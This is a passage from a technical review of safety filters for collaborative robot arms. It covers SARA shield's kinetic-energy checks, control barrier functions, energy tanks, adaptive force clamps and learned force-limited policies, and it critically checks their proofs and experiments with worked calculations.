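Thumm and colleagues check kinetic energy instead of force. Their filter is called SARA shield, short for Safe Autonomous human-robot collaboration through Reachability Analysis. For each robot link, each body part and each short time interval up to the standstill, it checks that one of these statements is true:

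(no contact is possible)
or (any contact would be free, and T < T_free)
or (a contact could trap the body part, and T < T_clamp)

T is the kinetic energy with which the link could strike. Only the joints between the base and that link count towards it, because joints further out do not move the link. T_free and T_clamp are the energy limits for that body part and tool shape from the earlier table. If any interval fails, the whole trajectory is rejected, even if the arm would slow down enough a moment later.

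For an edged tool near a hand, the energy limit is 0.375 joules if the hand is free and 0.02 joules if it is trapped. An arm that acts like 4.26 kg at the contact point, as Thumm and colleagues calculated for theirs, may therefore move at up to 0.42 metres per second near a free hand and 0.10 metres per second near a trapped one. A filter that cannot distinguish the two cases has to use the lower speed everywhere.

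Limits other than the table's are possible. To enforce the 50 N limit in the handover claim, an engineer would set the threshold to 0.010 joules and keep the motors' push within 10 N, without changing the induction argument.

### Free or trapped

A person can be trapped between the robot and a fixed object, such as a table, or between two links of the robot. SARA shield first assumes the worst, then looks for a reason to rule out clamping. For a table, any of the following is sufficient:

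- The body part cannot reach the table during the interval.
- The gap between the link and the table is wider than the body part.
- Every point of the link is moving away from the table's surface.

The last condition has to cover every point because a link can rotate. The end nearest the table may be rising while the other end swings down onto a hand. Thumm and colleagues derive a lower bound on the speed of all points in a link that also holds between two calculations. They use the 95th percentile of a German standard for the width of body parts, and assume that someone informs the system if an unusually large person works beside the robot.

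Two hands on top of each other may be too thick for a gap that one hand would fit through. SARA shield therefore treats body parts that could touch as a single part, adds up their widths, and applies the lowest of their limits for trapped contact.

### Speed without contact, and with it

To measure how much safety methods reduce productivity, Thumm and colleagues recorded 30 three-minute trials in which six people each did five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws. They simulated how far an arm would have got along a fixed pick-and-place path under different safety methods, compared with an arm that used none. The figures are means for a blunt tool.

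| Method | Progress | Provably safe under SARA's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop just in time, using reachability | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | No |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapped | 82.3% | Yes |
| Speed limit based on reflected mass | 83.4% | No |
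| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

A check took 0.41 milliseconds on average on a laptop processor, and the real arm received a command every 6 milliseconds. On that arm, SARA shield reached 93.7% and just-in-time stopping reached 55.9%.

The comparison supports the claim that permitting gentle contact saves a lot of time, but the evidence is weakened by two features of the setup. The robot stood still while the six people were recorded, so they did not have to avoid or make room for a moving arm, though the later test on the real arm suggests that this mattered little. The path was also fixed in advance. A learned policy that slows down near people, or moves straight toward their hands, could make much more or much less progress, although the safety argument would be the same.

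Classifying contacts raised progress from 82.3% to 92.6%, but the reason is also unclear. For a blunt tool, the published limits are the same for free and trapped contact, so telling the two apart should make no difference for a single body part. The rule for merged body parts may explain the gain, because without classification it would apply the lowest limit in the group almost all the time.

*X-Safe* (2026) criticises filters that replace unsafe actions with stops, because this reduces the policy's performance. Its filter corrects the action while keeping the policy's original direction of joint motion. SARA shield avoids part of the problem by slowing the arm along its path, but it cannot steer the arm around a person, so the policy has to learn to do that.

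### Force and pendulum tests

Thumm and colleagues tested trapped contacts with a certified measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They took five measurements for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, and none of the 100 exceeded its limit. A later section covers how much five measurements per combination can show about rare cases.

For these tests, the experimenters entered the position of the body part by hand, so the tests examine how permitted energy relates to measured force, but not how well the system tracks people or predicts their movements. The tests also include the effect of the motors, which may keep pushing after first touch and which the energy condition leaves out. The measurements suggest that this push was small enough on this arm with this controller, but another arm would need its own tests. No standard gives a force limit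 for sharp tools, so the researchers converted their energy limits into forces. A pass shows that the robot respects those limits, but not that the limits prevent cuts.

To test free contacts, the researchers had the arm strike a pendulum weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kg and calculated the energy the pendulum received from the height of its swing. They set SARA shield's threshold to values from 0.1 to 0.7 joules. The pendulum's energy stayed below the threshold in every case.

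The pendulum test is weaker evidence than it appears. By conservation of energy, the pendulum cannot receive more energy than the robot had at contact, apart from what the motors add. Thumm and colleagues argue the reverse, that the robot's energy cannot exceed the pendulum's. A low swing may mean that the robot was slow, or that the pendulum absorbed only part of its energy. In a perfectly elastic collision, an arm that acts like 4.26 kg would pass almost all its energy to a 4.1 kg pendulum but only 66% to the lightest one. At higher speeds, the measured energy was far below the threshold, and the researchers suspect that the collisions were not elastic. The test shows that stiff, free objects of those masses received less than the permitted energy. It does not cover the limits above 0.7 joules, which include 2.0 joules for a wedge against a free hand.

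Other engineers already use the limits without the filter. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports that a deployed robot's peak kinetic energy, 0.295 joules, is below the limits for blunt contact with the hand, arms and torso. This is a useful check of the trajectories the robot has run, but it doesn't guarantee that the next one will be within the limits, because nothing stops the policy from moving the robot faster. The result also depends on the contact being blunt, since 0.295 joules is about 15 times the limit for a hand trapped against an edge.

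### If the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that no body part approaches the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second. Thumm and Althoff's earlier work uses 2 metres per second, from the same standard. At that speed, a body part would travel about 90 mm farther during a 0.23-second stop. Beckert and colleagues tested what happens when a person moves faster than 1.6 metres per second, and found cases where the robot had not clearly stopped before the person could reach it. They also tried a model that covers all physically possible arm movements. With that model and a rule that the robot must stop before contact, a person had to stay two to three metres away for the robot to work freely.

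They solved this by running both checks. If the person moves at up to 1.6 metres per second, the robot stops before contact. If the person moves faster, the robot may still be moving at contact, but no point on it exceeds a set speed, which was 0.25 or 0.1 metres per second in the tests. SARA shield lacks this second check, although an energy limit could serve the same purpose.

SARA shield also relies on the earlier assumption that people do not actively move into a harmful contact. It uses the person's speed to work out whether a contact could happen, but not how hard it would be. Suppose the arm moves at 0.48 metres per second, which the blunt limit for a hand allows, and a free hand moves towards it at 1.6 metres per second. In the earlier spring model, the hand's motion raises the peak force from 95 N to about 413 N. Liu and Althoff's method would cover this case because it includes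 the hand's speed when calculating the collision.

The filter also needs the position of every body part, with a known maximum error and delay. In the experiments, a motion-tracking system supplied this. Cameras would be more practical, but proving a maximum error for a network that estimates poses from images is difficult. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed bounds with statistical ones. The method predicts a person's movement from stereo images and uses past prediction errors to set the size of the region reserved around each joint. These regions are 7.6 times smaller by volume than those based on a maximum speed.

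In exchange, the guarantee is only probabilistic. With 99.999% confidence, they bound the rate of dangerous failures at 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just inside the range for the reliability grade that collaborative robots usually need, though they note that the grade has other requirements too. The bound applies to a test distribution in which the person spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, someone who works beside the robot for the whole hour would face a rate about 26 times higher, which is outside that range. This version of the filter uses only the no-contact condition, so it would not permit a handover.

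The energy formula treats the joints as rigid, so it leaves out the energy stored in the gearboxes of many light arms, which twist slightly under load like a spring. If a joint has a stiffness of 10,000 newton-metres per radian and carries 20 newton-metres, it stores 0.02 joules. That is the entire limit for a hand trapped against an edge, although only part of that energy would reach the hand.

Finally, the filter needs information about every fixed object that could trap someone. If a colleague leaves a trolley beside the robot, SARA shield may classify a contact that traps someone against it as free. For an edged tool hitting a hand, it would then permit 0.375 joules instead of 0.02, almost 19 times the correct limit. In a workplace where objects move around, the filter could be set to treat every contact as trapped, but this reduced progress by about ten percentage points in the simulations.

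### Between two checks

The condition T < T_clamp has to hold at every moment, but SARA shield calculates the energy only at the two ends of each interval and takes the larger value. In principle, the arm could speed up and slow down again in between. The published proof does not cover the energy during that time. Thumm and colleagues do prove a bound on the speed of points on a link between calculations, but they use it only to decide whether the link is moving away from a surface.

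The gap is probably small. If the jerk is at most j, the speed in the middle of an interval of length Δt can exceed a linear interpolation between the speeds at its ends by at most jΔt²/8. Thumm and Althoff limited the jerk of their simulated arm to 400 radians per second cubed, which is 200 metres per second cubed at half a metre from the joint. With an interval of 6 milliseconds, the excess is at most 0.0009 metres per second. This adds up to 0.4% to the kinetic energy at 0.48 metres per second and about 2% at 0.10 metres per second.

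This estimate is for one joint. With several joints, the energy also changes because the arm's inertia depends on its posture. A complete proof would bound the second derivative of the energy, T̈, and use

T(t) ≤ max(T(t_a), T(t_b)) + (Δt²/8) · max|T̈|

where t_a and t_b are the ends of the interval. SARA shield already assumes known limits on each joint's speed, acceleration and jerk, so an engineer could calculate such a bound in advance and subtract it from the thresholds.

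Tracking error, the difference between planned and actual speed, may matter more. The energy condition uses the planned motion, and its published form has no term for this error. If the arm moved 0.02 metres per second faster than planned, the energy would be 9% higher at a planned speed of 0.48 metres per second and 44% higher at 0.10, the permitted speed for a hand trapped against an edge. An engineer who relies on the filter with sharp tools should therefore add the maximum speed error to the planned speed before calculating the energy.

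### Pressing after the impact

SARA shield limits the transient force but not the quasi-static force, which Thumm and colleagues leave to a separate reaction scheme. In their experiments, that scheme relied on a force sensor at the gripper, which does not measure contact with the forearm or elbow.

Liu and Althoff include sustained force in their check. They can do this partly because their controller behaves like a soft spring with a stiffness of 150 newtons per metre. Even if the target lies 100 mm beyond the surface, the arm pushes with only 15 N. A stiff position loop would not limit the force in this way.

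Stopping may not be enough for a stiff arm. At the blunt energy limit, the earlier spring formula gives a peak force of 271 N on a trapped hand. If the arm stopped at that moment and held its position, the force would stay near 271 N, almost twice Liu and Althoff's 140 N limit for sustained force. The arm has to back off or yield by about 1.7 mm within the first half second. Researchers have developed many controllers that react this way, but *Safe Robot Reflexes* (2025) reports that industry has adopted little beyond basic stopping.

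## Limiting force by energy budgets, barrier functions and compliance

SARA shield plans a complete stop for every motion it checks. A control barrier function replaces the planned stop with an inequality that involves only the robot's current state and its next command, so the filter has less to compute.

### A condition on the next command

The engineer chooses a function h of the robot's state that is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative in unsafe states. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

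ḣ + γh ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and γ is a positive constant. To see why this is enough, multiply h by e^(γt). The product changes at the rate (ḣ + γh)e^(γt), which is never negative, so the product never decreases and h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt). A robot that starts with h ≥ 0 therefore keeps h ≥ 0. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all.

As an example, treat the arm as a mass m with velocity v, pushed by a motor force u, and limit its kinetic energy to E_max. Then h = E_max − ½m‖v‖², and ḣ = −v·u, which is minus the power that the motors deliver. The condition becomes

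v·u ≤ γ(E_max − ½m‖v‖²)

With m = 4 kg, E_max = 0.30 J and a speed of 0.30 m/s, 0.12 J of the budget remains. If γ = 10 per second, the motors may deliver up to 1.2 W, a push of 4 N along the direction of motion. At 0.39 m/s, none of the budget remains, and the motors may only hold the speed or brake.

If the policy requests more, the filter solves a quadratic program, an optimisation with a squared objective and linear constraints:

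minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to v·u ≤ γh

The permitted commands fill one side of a plane, and the solution is the permitted command nearest to the request. If the request breaks the condition, the filter subtracts just enough force along v to satisfy it. For example, a request for 20 N forwards and 10 N sideways becomes 4 N forwards and 10 N sideways. The same program can include constraints on joint torque. Salt Ducaju, Olofsson and Johansson (2025), in *Model-Based Predictive Impedance Variation for Obstacle Avoidance in Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, note that such programs are convex, so a solver finds the true optimum and can keep up with a robot that takes 1,000 commands per second.

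The proof requires every safe state to have at least one command that satisfies the condition and that the motors can carry out. This requirement replaces SARA shield's stored braking manoeuvre. If a designer skips it, the filter may fail just when the arm reaches the boundary.

### Barriers on contact force

The obvious barrier function for a force limit is h = F_max − F. *Contact-Aware Safety in Soft Robots Using High-Order Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2025) uses it for robots with flexible bodies, because a barrier that forbids all contact makes the robot too cautious and rules out real collaboration. Calculating F requires a contact model, such as a spring and damper.

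If a trapped hand acts as a spring of stiffness k, compressed by x, then h = F_max − kx and ḣ = −kẋ, which doesn't contain the motor force. The motors change the arm's acceleration, and the contact force changes only after the arm has moved. The designer therefore applies the barrier idea twice, defining ψ = ḣ + γ₁h and requiring ψ̇ + γ₂ψ ≥ 0. If ψ is nonnegative at first touch, ψ and h both stay nonnegative.

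At first touch x = 0, so the starting requirement ψ ≥ 0 limits the contact speed to γ₁F_max/k. For a force limit of 50 N, the stiffness of 75 N/mm that DGUV lists for a hand, and γ₁ = 100 per second, this is 67 mm/s. Doubling γ₁ doubles the permitted speed but quadruples the braking force required at that speed. At the maximum permitted contact speed, an arm with a reflected mass of 4.26 kg would immediately have to brake with 28 N for γ₁ = 100 per second and with 114 N for γ₁ = 200 per second. If the hand is twice as stiff as modeled, the safe contact speed halves.

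A force barrier therefore still needs a speed limit before contact and an upper bound on stiffness. Zhang and colleagues write that the repeated differentiation is a recurring difficulty for force limits, and that a single smooth barrier often stops being valid when the contact changes between free motion, sticking and sliding.

### Barriers on kinetic energy

An energy barrier does not need a contact model. A rigid arm's kinetic energy changes at the rate q̇ᵀ(τ − g + τ_ext), where q̇ contains the joint speeds, τ the motor torques, g the torques that hold the arm up against gravity, and τ_ext the external torques. The motor torques appear linearly in this first derivative, so the barrier places a linear constraint on them.

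*Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes such a filter for torque-controlled robots and reports experiments with it. The filter limits the energy of the whole arm. A version that limits only the energy transferable in a given direction was still in development.

The energy budget can also depend on distance. *Safety-Critical Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems* (Singletary, Kolathaya and Ames, 2020) combined kinetic energy with an ordinary position barrier and demonstrated the result in simulation on a six-joint arm. With a barrier such as h = a·d − T, where d is the distance to an obstacle, T is the kinetic energy and a is a constant force, the permitted energy shrinks as the arm approaches the obstacle. This barrier brings the arm to rest at the obstacle. Adding a constant E_max to h would permit gentle contact.

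A fixed energy budget can greatly reduce a robot's speed. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, calculated the speeds that the standard's pain limits allow for a Franka Panda arm without a tool. If the limit only has to protect a free hand, and is calculated from the reflected mass for each posture and direction, the arm may move at 2.2 m/s on average. If the limit has to allow for a trapped hand, and is calculated from the standard's fixed mass, the average falls to 0.31 m/s, 14% of the first figure. If the robot cannot detect which body part it might hit, the limit has to protect the face, and the speed falls to about 0.10 m/s.

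### Energy tanks

An energy tank is a number in the control software that limits how much energy the motors can add to the arm. It starts at a chosen level, and the software subtracts any work the motors do on the arm. When the tank reaches its floor, the motors may add no more energy. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023) prove the resulting bound in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*. Let T be the arm's kinetic energy and S the tank level. In free motion, every joule that leaves the tank enters the arm, so T + S stays constant. Since S never falls below its floor S_min, T can never exceed T(0) + S(0) − S_min.

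At each control cycle, the program scales the requested force by the factor α closest to 1 that keeps the energy tank above its minimum level. This preserves the direction of the force and needs only forces and velocities, not the arm's inertia matrix.

The researchers simulated a seven-joint arm whose energy tank started at 5.0 J with a floor of 3.4 J, leaving the 1.6 J permitted for contact with the chest. When the shoulders became the nearest body part, the software lowered the floor to 2.5 J, which raised the energy budget to 2.5 J. The arm at times exceeded the speed limits of 0.29 and 0.37 m/s from the standard's formula while staying within the energy budget. Later it had to stay below 0.37 m/s because the motion of its other joints had used up the energy. The researchers had not yet tested the method on a real arm.

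If a person pushes the arm along, its kinetic energy rises without drawing from the tank, so Benzi and colleagues subtract that energy from the tank too. If the arm slows down against something, they add the lost energy back, since otherwise the robot would run out of energy for its task. The kinetic energy stays bounded in both cases, but the refill affects how hard the arm can press. A budget of 0.30 J with no refill limits the total work on a trapped hand and keeps the force at or below 212 N. When the tank is refilled, an arm that presses slowly recovers all the energy the hand absorbs, so the tank stays full and the force can rise as high as the controller commands.

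### Why a passive robot can press hard

Engineers use energy tanks mainly to ensure passivity. A passive robot never gives out more energy than it had stored at the start plus what it has received from outside. Two passive systems remain stable when they touch, so the engineer can guarantee stability without a model of a person touching the robot. Salt Ducaju and colleagues prove passivity for impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a damped spring attached to its target.

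A stretched spring is also passive. If the target lies 100 mm beyond a palm that cannot move, and the controller's stiffness is 2,000 N/m, the arm stores 10 J in its virtual spring and presses with 200 N. It can keep pressing indefinitely, because a force on something motionless transfers no energy.

Zanella and colleagues say that passivity is commonly mistaken for safety. A tank that starts with a very large amount of energy satisfies the definition of passivity but never constrains the robot, which may release much of that energy in a very short time. Researchers have therefore added limits on power, the rate at which energy leaves the tank. A power limit slows the release but still allows any force at zero speed.

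### ContactRL's energy budget

The robot that takes a screw from a person's palm has an energy filter of this kind. Its policy already had a force term in its reward. The final version weights the reach term by 1, the force term by 2, and the terms for smoothness and for slowing near the hand by 1 each. Doubling the weight on force without the last two terms made the robot overly cautious. (The printed formula adds the smoothness term with a positive sign, which would reward jerky motion. The text calls it a penalty, so this is presumably a misprint.)

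In 1,000 simulated episodes with randomly placed hands, ContactRL's policy succeeded in 87% of attempts. Two established algorithms that treat force as a constraint during training succeeded in 33% and 56%. The second, a constrained version of the learning algorithm ContactRL uses, had the same 0.2% rate of excessive force as ContactRL, so ContactRL's advantage over it was a higher success rate.

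On the real arm, Mulkana and colleagues added the filter. Every 4 milliseconds it smooths the policy's velocity command and calculates ½mv² with m = 0.93 kg. If the result exceeds 0.30 J, it shortens the velocity vector until the energy fits. Although the designers describe the filter as a quadratic program with a barrier and a goal-reaching condition, the procedure they list amounts to a speed cap:

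v_max = √(2 × 0.30 / 0.93) = 0.80 m/s

They argue that because force depends on how quickly momentum changes, the energy limit also keeps the contact force below 50 N. The premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. At the energy limit, a 0.93 kg mass has a momentum of 0.75 newton-seconds. Stopping it with an average force of 50 N takes 15 milliseconds, but the energy limit doesn't ensure that the stop takes this long, because the stopping time depends on the hand's stiffness. At 75 N/mm, the mass stops in 5.5 milliseconds, and the earlier spring formulas give a peak force of 212 N on a trapped hand and 133 N on a free 0.6 kg hand.

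An energy of 0.30 J keeps the force on a trapped hand within 50 N only if the hand's stiffness is at most 4.2 N/mm, about one eighteenth of the listed value. The force from a given energy grows with the square root of the stiffness. Mulkana and colleagues describe their safety envelope as independent of the hand's mechanical properties, which is true of the energy but not of the resulting force.

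The stated mass of 0.93 kg for the UR3e arm and gripper together is also doubtful, because the gripper alone weighs about 0.9 kg. For a contact in line with the gripper's centre of mass, the arm can only add to the reflected mass. The motors also add to it, because a gearbox multiplies a rotor's inertia by the square of the gear ratio. With an assumed rotor inertia of 0.00001 kg·m² and a ratio of 100, one joint contributes 0.1 kg·m², which acts like 1.1 kg at a distance of 0.3 m if the gearbox is rigid.

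The table shows what the same speed cap permits for different masses when the motors add no force. The 4.26 kg value comes from a different arm, used in the SARA shield experiments.

| Reflected mass | Energy at 0.80 m/s | Peak on a trapped hand | Peak on a free hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 kg | 0.30 J | 212 N | 133 N |
| 2 kg | 0.65 J | 311 N | 149 N |
| 4.26 kg | 1.37 J | 454 N | 160 N |

The arm's mass has little effect on the force on a free hand, because a light hand recoils from a heavy arm almost as it would from a moving wall, but it greatly affects the force on a trapped hand. The 0.30 J budget is below the published blunt limit of 0.49 J for a hand, so it would be a reasonable pain limit if the mass were right. With a mass of 4.26 kg, the speed cap permits nearly three times the published energy limit. That cap is also about nine times the speed at which such an arm stays within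 50 N on a trapped hand.

### What the 360 handovers measured

All 360 peak forces were below 10 N, 95% were below 7 N, and most were below 3 N. Cylinders and screws led to higher forces than cubes, and the pose that brought the hand closer to the robot led to higher forces than the other. The degrees of freedom printed for these comparisons fit eight participants, not the twelve who took part, so the analysis may have left some people out.

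The force sensor sits between the arm and the gripper. When the palm stops the gripper, the sensor measures only the force that slows the arm behind it, unless the software corrects for the gripper's own deceleration. If the total reflected mass is 4.26 kg and the gripper makes up 0.93 kg of that, a reading of 10 N corresponds to about 13 N at the fingertips. The sensor also took a reading only every 4 milliseconds, so it could miss a few per cent of the peak force from an arm that heavy. Neither effect would bring the measured forces close to 50 N.

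However, the low forces do not confirm the energy argument. In the spring model, an arm with a reflected mass of 4.26 kg produces 10 N on a free hand if it arrives at 0.05 m/s, a sixteenth of the speed cap. The gentle contacts therefore probably came from the policy's slow approach, cautious participants and soft palms. Testing the bound would require driving the gripper at 0.80 m/s into a measuring device as stiff as a hand.

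The mathematics proves only that the commanded speed never exceeds 0.80 m/s and that, if the arm tracks its commands exactly and behaves like a 0.93 kg mass, its kinetic energy never exceeds 0.30 J. The 50 N limit is not proved, and it was not tested for the fastest motion that the filter permits. In the terms that Kim and colleagues use, the handovers give empirical evidence about force, but the filter's formal guarantee covers only commanded speed and, under these assumptions, kinetic energy.

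### Pressing without moving

Even a correct energy limit would not prevent sustained pressing. When the arm is at rest, the left side of the condition v·u ≤ γh is zero and the whole energy budget is available, so every motor force satisfies the condition. A stalled arm may therefore push as hard as its motors allow.

The same problem occurs at low speed. At 10 mm/s, a mass of 0.93 kg has less than 0.00005 J of kinetic energy, about one six-thousandth of ContactRL's budget. If the arm holds its position stiffly and a table supports the hand, the force passes 50 N after 0.67 mm of travel, which takes 67 milliseconds. No speed cap that still lets the robot work could prevent this. According to Zanella and colleagues, current standards also do little to address safety during sustained contact, such as when a person and a robot carry a part together.

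Compliance limits the sustained force if the software also caps the distance between the target and the gripper, as Cufino and colleagues do. With a controller stiffness K_c of 500 N/m and a cap δ of 50 mm, the force at rest is at most K_cδ, or 25 N. However, a soft arm is less accurate because it also yields to friction and to the weight of a part.

The virtual spring stores energy, which a kinetic-energy limit overlooks. In this example it holds 0.63 J. If the hand slips away, the spring pulls the arm towards its target, and a 4 kg arm can reach 0.56 m/s before it hits something else. Zanella and colleagues describe several controllers that therefore limit the sum of kinetic and spring energy, by reducing the stiffness when the sum gets too high. For a single spring with a fixed stiffness, a limit E on this sum also limits the force at rest:

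½K_cδ² ≤ E, so K_cδ ≤ √(2K_cE)

With E = 0.30 J, the force is at most 17 N for a stiffness of 500 N/m and 110 N for 20,000 N/m. An energy budget can therefore limit pressing force only if the controller's stiffness is also limited.

### A force clamp that tightens on contact

A force clamp limits the push directly, but a fixed one has to allow for the most demanding task, as with torque. Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *SHaRe-RL*, solve this with a clamp that depends on the measured contact force F:

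F_lim = F_max × [α_min + (1 − α_min)e^(−F/θ)]

In free space, F is zero and the clamp equals F_max, which is set to 30 N along each axis. As F rises, the clamp falls towards α_min × F_max. The constant θ determines the force at which the clamp equals the measured force, here 5 N.

They developed the clamp so that a UR3e arm could learn on real hardware to insert industrial connectors with 0.2 to 0.4 mm of clearance. After three hours of training, the policy succeeded in all 20 test runs and took 3.5 seconds on average, one second less than a human expert controlling the arm remotely. While they collected demonstrations, the success rate was 100% with the adaptive clamp and 90% with a fixed cap on the distance between target and arm.

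The proof assumes rigid contact, in which the force measured at one step equals the force commanded at the step before. If the policy always commands more force than the clamp allows, each measured force is a function of the previous one. The sequence settles at 5 N if the slope of that function at 5 N is between −1 and 1. A steeper slope would make the force oscillate with growing amplitude. For limits of 30 and 5 N, this requires α_min above about 0.104.

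With an illustrative α_min of 0.12, θ is 1.70 N and the forces in successive steps are 30, 3.6, 6.8, 4.1 and 6.0 N, converging to 5 N. The only limit that holds from the first step is 30 N. This limit applies to the command alone, because the rigid-contact assumption leaves out the arm's momentum.

A spring model of the hand shows how much this matters. Suppose the clamp reacts instantly and the policy keeps asking for the maximum. By the same energy balance as before, an arm that arrives at speed v produces a peak of

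F = 3.6 + √(103 + mkv²) newtons

If the arm starts from rest against the skin, the peak force is 13.7 N, whereas a constant push of 30 N would produce a peak of 60 N. At a contact speed of 0.10 m/s, with a mass of 4.26 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the peak is 61 N, almost all of it from momentum.

In 20 collisions with a rigid stop under a 20 N command, the measured force took 0.30 seconds on average to settle within 1 N of the 5 N target. An impact on a trapped hand peaks much sooner, after about 12 milliseconds. The settling time therefore supports only the claim about sustained force, although Stranghöner and colleagues interpret the test as evidence that the clamp also reduces impact energy.

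The clamp also acts on each axis separately. Three axes at 5 N combine to 8.7 N, and three at 30 N combine to 52 N. In the connector task most of the force was along one axis, so this had no visible effect. Like SARA shield's reaction scheme, the clamp misses contact with the elbow or forearm.

A handover needs both an energy limit, for the impact, and a force clamp, for the pressing that follows.

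### When no command satisfies the filter

A quadratic program can be infeasible, meaning that no command satisfies all its constraints. Benzi and colleagues avoid this within a fixed budget because α = 0, which means no push, is always allowed. The guarantee weakens when the budget falls. Suppose the arm carries 2.5 J near a shoulder, and then the chest, which has a limit of 1.6 J, becomes the nearest body part. Setting α to zero leaves the arm's energy at 2.5 J, and removing the excess within one 1-millisecond cycle would take 900 W of braking power. Their simulation only raises the budget, and they list a safety proof for the switching phase as future work. One remedy is to lower the budget gradually as the arm approaches the body part, as in the barrier h = E_max + a·d − T, where the coefficient a is no larger than the braking force that the arm can always achieve.

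Sampling creates a different gap because the proof of the barrier condition assumes that the filter adjusts the command continuously, while a real filter holds each command until the next cycle. When the 4 kg arm from the first example moves at 0.01 m/s, the 3 W power limit permits a push of 300 N. Holding this push for 4 milliseconds brings the arm's energy to 0.19 J, within the 0.30 J budget, but holding it for the 40 milliseconds between a typical policy's actions brings the energy to 18 J.

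The remedy is to impose the limit on the state at the end of the cycle:

½m‖v + uΔt/m‖² ≤ E_max

This reduces the permitted push to 38 N for the 40-millisecond cycle. Under a constant force, the kinetic energy of a single mass is highest at one end of the cycle, so an energy limit met at both ends is also met between them. Energy tanks have a similar error if the software multiplies the force by the velocity at the start of the cycle, because that product is zero for an arm at rest, whatever the force. Multiplying the force by the distance the arm moved gives the correct work, but only after the cycle has ended, so the tank needs a reserve for one cycle.

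A faster filter shrinks these errors. Salt Ducaju and colleagues wanted their filter to look several steps ahead and still run at 1,000 updates per second. Their barrier keeps the arm outside a sphere, for example around the operator's head, which gives a quadratic constraint that is hard to solve in general. They replace the sphere with a flat plane that touches it at the point nearest the arm. This makes the constraint linear but also rules out some free space beside the sphere. In experiments with a real arm, looking ahead reduced both the risk of unwanted collisions and the deviation from the intended path.

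Constraints can also conflict with each other. If the arm can move away from a person's head only by pressing harder on a trapped hand, a distance barrier and a force barrier may have no command in common. *Safe Force/Position Tracking Control via Control Barrier Functions* (2024) merges six barriers, for force, position and orientation, into one with a smooth approximation of their minimum. A common formula for this is

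h = −(1/η) ln(e^(−ηh₁) + … + e^(−ηh₆))

which is never larger than the smallest of the six, so h ≥ 0 guarantees all of them. A single barrier is easier to analyse than six, but merging cannot create a safe command where none exists. Energy and power limits can compete in the same way. Zanella and colleagues describe a tank design that uses barrier functions to limit power from above and stored energy from below, so that the task can finish. It cannot strictly enforce upper limits on both energy and power at once, which makes compliance with the ISO limits harder to verify.

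Designers usually handle conflicts between constraints by ranking them. The program may violate a low-ranking one, such as progress towards the goal, for a large penalty in the objective, while the force limit stays strict. Ranking doesn't help if two strict limits that protect the same person conflict. The engineer then has to prevent such situations, for instance by leaving enough room behind the person's hand that the arm cannot trap it.

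## Putting a confidence figure on a force limit

Energy filters and force clamps restrict a policy from outside. Engineers can also train the policy itself to respect a stated limit, but then nothing prevents it from exceeding the limit. The evidence for its safety is how often it complies in trials, and the strength of that evidence depends on the number of trials and how similar they are to each other.

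### Policies that receive the limit as an input

In *FORGE*, Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained assembly policies in simulation with a force threshold as one of the inputs. They varied the threshold between 5 and 10 newtons during training and reduced the policy's reward in proportion to any force above it, so an engineer can change the threshold later without retraining. They tested the policies on a real seven-joint arm in peg insertion, gear meshing and nut threading, with 45 trials per task.

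The policies were gentler than two alternatives that could not sense force, which had average peak forces of 17 to 22 N. But the policies' peaks still averaged 12.8 N for the peg, 15.1 N for the gear and 14.5 N for the nut, all above the highest threshold used in training. The claim that the policy respects its threshold is based on a test that compared the mean force in each trial, not the peak, with a threshold of 7.5 N.

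The policy also exceeded the threshold in a test with a snap-fit buckle. The buckle needed 15 N to close. The threshold started at 7.5 N and rose by 5 N after each failed attempt, so a policy that obeyed it could close the buckle only on the third attempt, at 17.5 N. In one of ten trials, the buckle closed on the second attempt, when the threshold was 12.5 N.

The low-level controller also had a large effect on peak force. A version trained without the force penalty and run at low stiffness averaged lower peak forces than the full method (11.9 N for the peg and 11.0 N for the gear), but it completed fewer insertions. The controller caps the distance between the target and the gripper, so a lower stiffness reduces the force at rest.

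*Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Nguyen, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses the same kind of penalty for a policy that runs beneath other controllers. In simulation, two arms squeezed a box with at most 2 N, the training threshold, even when the commanded hand positions were 17.5 cm inside the box. The real robot has no force sensors, so the force on the actual box was not measured.

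### Does the policy respond to the limit?

A policy can comply with a force limit without responding to it, because it is always gentle. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) describes an experiment that separates the two explanations. A simulated arm pushes a peg into a hole tilted by 17°. Each task has a limit on the force along the hole, between 6.5 and 9.0 N in training, and a permitted range for the controller's gain, which sets how stiffly the arm follows its target. The policy receives the force limit and chooses small corrections, a speed of advance and a gain. Software then clips the gain to the permitted range, which guarantees that the gain limit holds, but the policy has to learn to comply with the force limit.

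An episode counted as compliant if the peg went in and the force stayed within the limit at every simulation step. The policy was compliant in 85.8% of episodes, compared with 50.1% for a fixed-gain controller. The policy inserted the peg in 96.5% of episodes, so in about one in nine episodes the peg went in but the force exceeded the limit.

The same policy trained without the force limit as an input complied in 82.4% of episodes, a difference that is not statistically significant. Another version, which received the gain range but not the force limit, complied in 89.3% by being cautious everywhere. He and Deng therefore varied the limit in eleven steps, kept everything else fixed, and recorded the speed the policy requested on a scale from −1 to 1. The requested speed rose by 0.282 per newton for the policy that received the limit and by 0.000143 per newton for the one that did not. At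 the tightest limit, 6.5 N, the first complied in 36.9% of episodes and the second in 3.1%.

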